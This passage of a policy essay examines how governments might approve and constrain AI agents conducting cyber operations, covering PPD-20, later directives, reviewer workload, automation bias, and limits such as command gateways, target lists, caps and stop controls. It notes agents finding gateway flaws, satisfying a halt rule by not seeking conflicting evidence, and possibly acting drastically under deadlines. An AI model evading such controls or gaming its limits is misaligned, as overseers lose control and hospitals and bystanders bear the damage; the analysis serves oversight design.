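The United States has delegated decisions about cyber operations before, though mainly to people. President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked it the next year. The directive required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included deaths, significant property damage, significant retaliation and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy.

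PPD-20 offered two ways to act without asking the president each time. For persistent malicious activity, departments would write criteria and procedures for the president to approve in advance. For an imminent threat or an attack in progress, the defence secretary or another department head could order an "Emergency Cyber Action" if there was no time to get the president's approval.

The department head first had to find that the action was necessary for self-defence, to prevent either imminent loss of life or lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions. Network defence and law enforcement had to be insufficient or too slow. The action had to be non-lethal, no larger or longer than necessary, and unlikely to have significant consequences. The president had to receive a report as soon as feasible.

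The hospital would rarely meet these conditions, because blocking the server is usually enough. Urgency shortened the chain of approval only for operations that officials expected to be mild. The same limit makes sense for agents, because a drastic action does more harm if the facts are wrong. Even in an emergency, a very senior person made the decision, and the directive did not expressly give that task to software.

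In 2014 Snowden told *Wired* about an NSA programme called MonsterMind, which would automatically detect and block foreign cyberattacks and could also strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers disguise their origin, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. Snowden's account is the main public evidence for MonsterMind, so it is unclear whether the NSA ever used the counterattack function.

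Jensen and Work describe the PPD-20 process as slow, with nobody clearly responsible for settling disagreements between departments. Departments often avoided it by acting under other legal authorities. An approval process for agents could fail in the same way if it were so slow that people looked for ways around it.

President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It let the Pentagon and its Cyber Command start operations without first getting White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and press reports in 2022 suggested most of the delegated authority would survive. The text is classified and no successor has been made public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a commander may delegate the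 decision to an AI agent.

The Pentagon's public rules on autonomous weapons do not fill this gap. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Haataja points out that it excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. A 2023 revision kept an exclusion for cyber capabilities.

The directive on autonomy in weapons is due for another revision. President Trump ordered the update in June 2026 when he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* reported a 90-day deadline, which would have expired around 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as shifting the priority from cautious governance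 to speed of adoption, so a strict new rule for cyber agents seems unlikely.

### How much can people review?

Suppose agents defending a country's hospitals and companies propose 600 operations a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 200 hours, or 25 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If the government hired only five, each proposal would get four minutes.

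Attacks also come in bursts. An office that spread the same work over 24 hours would need nine reviewers on duty at a time, and together they could clear 27 proposals an hour. If one criminal campaign produced 300 proposals at once, the last would wait about 11 hours, even if no others arrived.

However, people do not need to review every proposal. If 540 of the 600 only ask to block traffic at the defender's own boundary, advance approval could cover them. The other 60 would take 20 hours to review, which three reviewers could manage. Advance approval for blocking therefore makes it easier to require a human decision before an agent enters someone else's machine.

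More time does not guarantee a careful review, because people tend to accept what a machine recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a usually reliable automatic aid missed more events than people without one. They also followed its bad advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and found the same bias in experts and beginners. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

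Time pressure makes such errors more dangerous. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the military had trained its operators to trust the software. The crews could intervene, but they had little time and little reason to doubt the system's output.

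If an agent rarely makes mistakes, its reviewers may become worse at catching them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Reading a case file is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 99 sound proposals may well fail to notice that the hundredth wrongly targets a clinic. Airports address a similar problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. An approval office could likewise include proposals it knows to be wrong and measure how many its reviewers reject.

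### Limits for an advance approval

A written limit protects the clinic only if something other than the agent enforces it. Engineers could deny the agent a direct internet connection and send its commands through a gateway, a simple program that holds the passwords and checks each command against the approval. The gateway would not obey instructions planted on the attackers' server, as a language model might. But the gateway could have flaws, and agents can be good at finding them, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026.

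A list of permitted actions prevents the agent from wiping a disk when it only needs to block traffic. But the list can fail if permissions that look harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an agent that may change passwords but not delete files could still lock a clinic out of its records.

A list of approved targets keeps the agent from following a connection to a machine that isn't on it. Since network addresses can be reassigned, each entry should also include something harder to transfer, such as the cryptographic key a server uses to identify itself. The list does not protect a machine that officials include by mistake.

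Limiting where an agent may act reduces the risk of violating another state's sovereignty. PPD-20 generally required the consent of countries where officials expected an operation to have effects. Software usually infers a machine's country from databases of network addresses, and these databases can be wrong. Attackers can also exploit territorial limits. Jensen and Work note that Russian military intelligence leased servers in Arizona while targeting the 2016 US election, which made it difficult for American intelligence and military agencies to respond.

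Requiring an agent's actions to be reversible guards against permanent loss. Before changing a file, for example, the agent might have to show that it can restore the original from a copy. This safeguard fails if the agent then loses access to the server, or if even a temporary interruption is enough to harm a hospital patient.

A cap on the number of machines an agent can act on limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If the agent mistakes a common program for malware, a cap of five means it damages five servers instead of thousands. The cap must cover all copies of the agent together, because 1,200 agents with a cap of five each could reach 6,000 machines. A cap on machines also does not account for how many people depend on each one.

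An expiry time on an approval prevents the agent from acting on old information, such as an address the attackers stopped using yesterday. If approvals expire too quickly, officials may start renewing them without review. A deadline might also lead the agent to take drastic steps, as it may have done with GPT-5.2 in Payne's nuclear simulations. The gateway could therefore track the deadline without telling the agent about it.

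An independent stop control is meant to halt an agent that is already going wrong. One design would make the agent's access expire every minute unless a separate monitor renewed it, so that a lost connection would also stop the agent. This design would act too slowly to prevent a deletion that takes two seconds, and stopping the agent halfway through a repair could leave the server broken. An attacker who learned to trigger the control could also switch off the defence.

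A rule to halt when evidence conflicts would have helped with Olympic Destroyer, because the forged record did not match the rest of the file. But an agent could satisfy this rule by not looking for conflicting evidence. The approval should therefore name independent sources that must agree before the agent acts, such as the hospital's logs and the hosting company's customer records. Attackers could plant conflicting evidence to make the agent halt, but this would do the hospital little harm if it kept blocking the server.

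### Proposals from 2026

The most detailed proposal is *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It covers agents that could run an entire campaign by themselves. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, a short version of the argument, sets the threshold for such agents at work that now takes roughly tens of experienced hackers several months.

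IAPS suggests that high-risk offensive operations might require approval from a president or minister, based on a documented risk assessment. If an operation aims to destroy physical systems, a person should also watch throughout and be able to override the agent. States would promise not to use such agents against critical infrastructure or civilian targets. Approval at that level would work for a few major operations a year, but it leaves open who should approve the many small intrusions that active defence could involve. IAPS expects each state to set its own approval thresholds.

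The report also recommends that a second agent, with greater privileges, monitor the first and have the power to shut it down. IAPS accepts that technical safeguards may not hold against a system designed to defeat security measures. It also assumes that operators will often cut contact with their agents to avoid detection. The hospital's agent would have less need to hide, so its operators could maintain a live connection to stop it.

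Csernatoni and Pawlak want political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk "deployments". They also want limits on what agents may do, logs of their actions and a way to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. But one deployment can include many operations. A minister who approved the hospital's agent once might be approving its entry into hundreds of servers, so this proposal could amount to advance approval at a very high level.

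In *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Baldoni (2026) distinguishes between systems a company controls and those it does not. Governments would set thresholds in advance, and companies could then take narrow, reversible measures on their own systems, such as revoking access or suspending an agent. A defensive agent could block connections or redirect traffic almost instantly. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would require government authorisation.

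This limit is practical because a company usually knows which systems it controls, even when it does not know who is attacking it. But Baldoni does not specify whether a government must authorise each entry or could authorise a whole class of entries beforehand, which is the most important detail for the clinic.

In *AI-Cyber Operations*, Bearman (2026) observes that the August 2026 memorandum on the American programme for private companies does not exclude operations by AI agents, and calls for safeguards from both government and industry. The memorandum already requires written approval of every operation, so the main gap is control over what an agent does after officials have approved the operation.

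American, British, Australian and other allied cyber agencies have issued joint guidance for organisations that use AI agents. Its main recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), are minimal access rights, close monitoring, gradual deployment and mandatory human approval for high-risk actions. The guidance covers agents in general, but entering a stranger's server would surely count as high-risk.

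### Wider delegation or a ban

Supporters of wider delegation argue that human approval is becoming a bottleneck. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* observes that until recently people had to take part because the technology could not finish an operation alone. Their involvement is now a choice, and it slows the operation. Thomas Lind, who directed policy at the White House cyber office until June 2026, also thinks the spread of advanced AI tools has drastically shortened the time available to respond, according to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine* (2026).

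US Army Cyber Command has already mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, including some that act as network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such teams mainly protect the military's own networks, where advance approval is easiest to justify.

The best argument for removing reviewers is that a reviewer who signs without reading adds delay but no safety, and the same people might do more good by writing and testing rules. This is persuasive when a response must happen within seconds and a mistake does little harm, which describes blocking much better than entering the server. If reviewers are overworked, sending them fewer proposals or hiring more reviewers is worth trying before removing them.

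The main argument for a ban is that the limits are weak. If an agent can break through the controls that confine it, a long list of conditions may give officials false confidence. IAPS adds that, under the law of armed conflict, an operation may be inherently indiscriminate if the risk of losing control of the agent is high enough. A ban would also be simpler than eight separate limits, and people could not relax it one exception at a time.

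IAPS nevertheless considers an outright international ban unlikely in the near term, and possibly self-defeating. States want such agents for espionage and other purposes, and decades of debate have not produced a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A ban would also be hard to verify, because the clinic's logs would look the same whether or not an officer had approved the intrusion. Csernatoni and Pawlak still want the European Union to push for international constraints, but think that effort would need credible deterrence to back it.

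Without a treaty, a state could still require a human decision before any of its own agents enters an outside machine, as an American programme does for its contractors. Rival states might gain some speed by not adopting the same rule, but a hospital, for example, could still block their attacks automatically.

### What AI developers allow

An agent that breaks into servers also needs a model whose developer permits this. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid destroying, compromising or breaching another's system. Google's policy forbids using its models to disrupt other people's infrastructure. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids malicious attacks on computers and networks, though the company supports searching for flaws with the owner's consent. Under these versions of the policies, a hospital could test its own defences but apparently not enter the server in state B without the server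 owner's agreement.

It is less clear whether a government's approval could replace the owner's consent. When Anthropic allowed some government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis in 2024, it kept its restrictions on "malicious cyber operations". A government could argue that an operation it has lawfully approved is not malicious.

Governments can also pressure developers. In February 2026, the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude models, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI received a military contract within hours. The dispute did not settle whether Anthropic would allow Claude to break into foreign servers, which was not one of the two uses it refused.

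Developers may not be able to enforce their policies either. According to the White House, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify AI that American forces depend on. A developer that saw its model attacking the clinic might therefore have no right to switch it off. If the agent used a model with downloadable weights, the developer might not even know about the attack. Usage policies can stop some customers, but they are a poor substitute for limits that the approving government enforces itself.

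The table below applies the 2026 proposals to the five kinds of action. Where a proposal does not mention an action, the entry is based on the proposal's general rule.

| Action | Baldoni | IAPS | Csernatoni and Pawlak | August 2026 US memorandum, to which Bearman would add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an attack inside the defender's network | Advance approval | No special approval | Advance limits and logging | No federal approval |
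| Setting decoys and traps inside the network | Advance approval | No special approval | Advance limits and logging | No federal approval |
| Entering an outside machine to collect information | Government authorisation, either for each operation or in advance | President or minister if high-risk; otherwise each state decides | Political approval of the deployment if high-risk | Written human approval of each operation |
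| Removing malicious software from an outside machine | Government authorisation, either for each operation or in advance | President or minister if high-risk; otherwise each state decides | Political approval of the deployment if high-risk | Written human approval of each operation |
| Disrupting or destroying attackers' systems | Government authorisation, either for each operation or in advance | President or minister if high-risk, with a person watching throughout if the aim is physical destruction | Political approval of the deployment if high-risk, with red lines for hospitals and civilian critical infrastructure | Written human approval of each operation; none allowed if death, serious injury or a use of force is likely |
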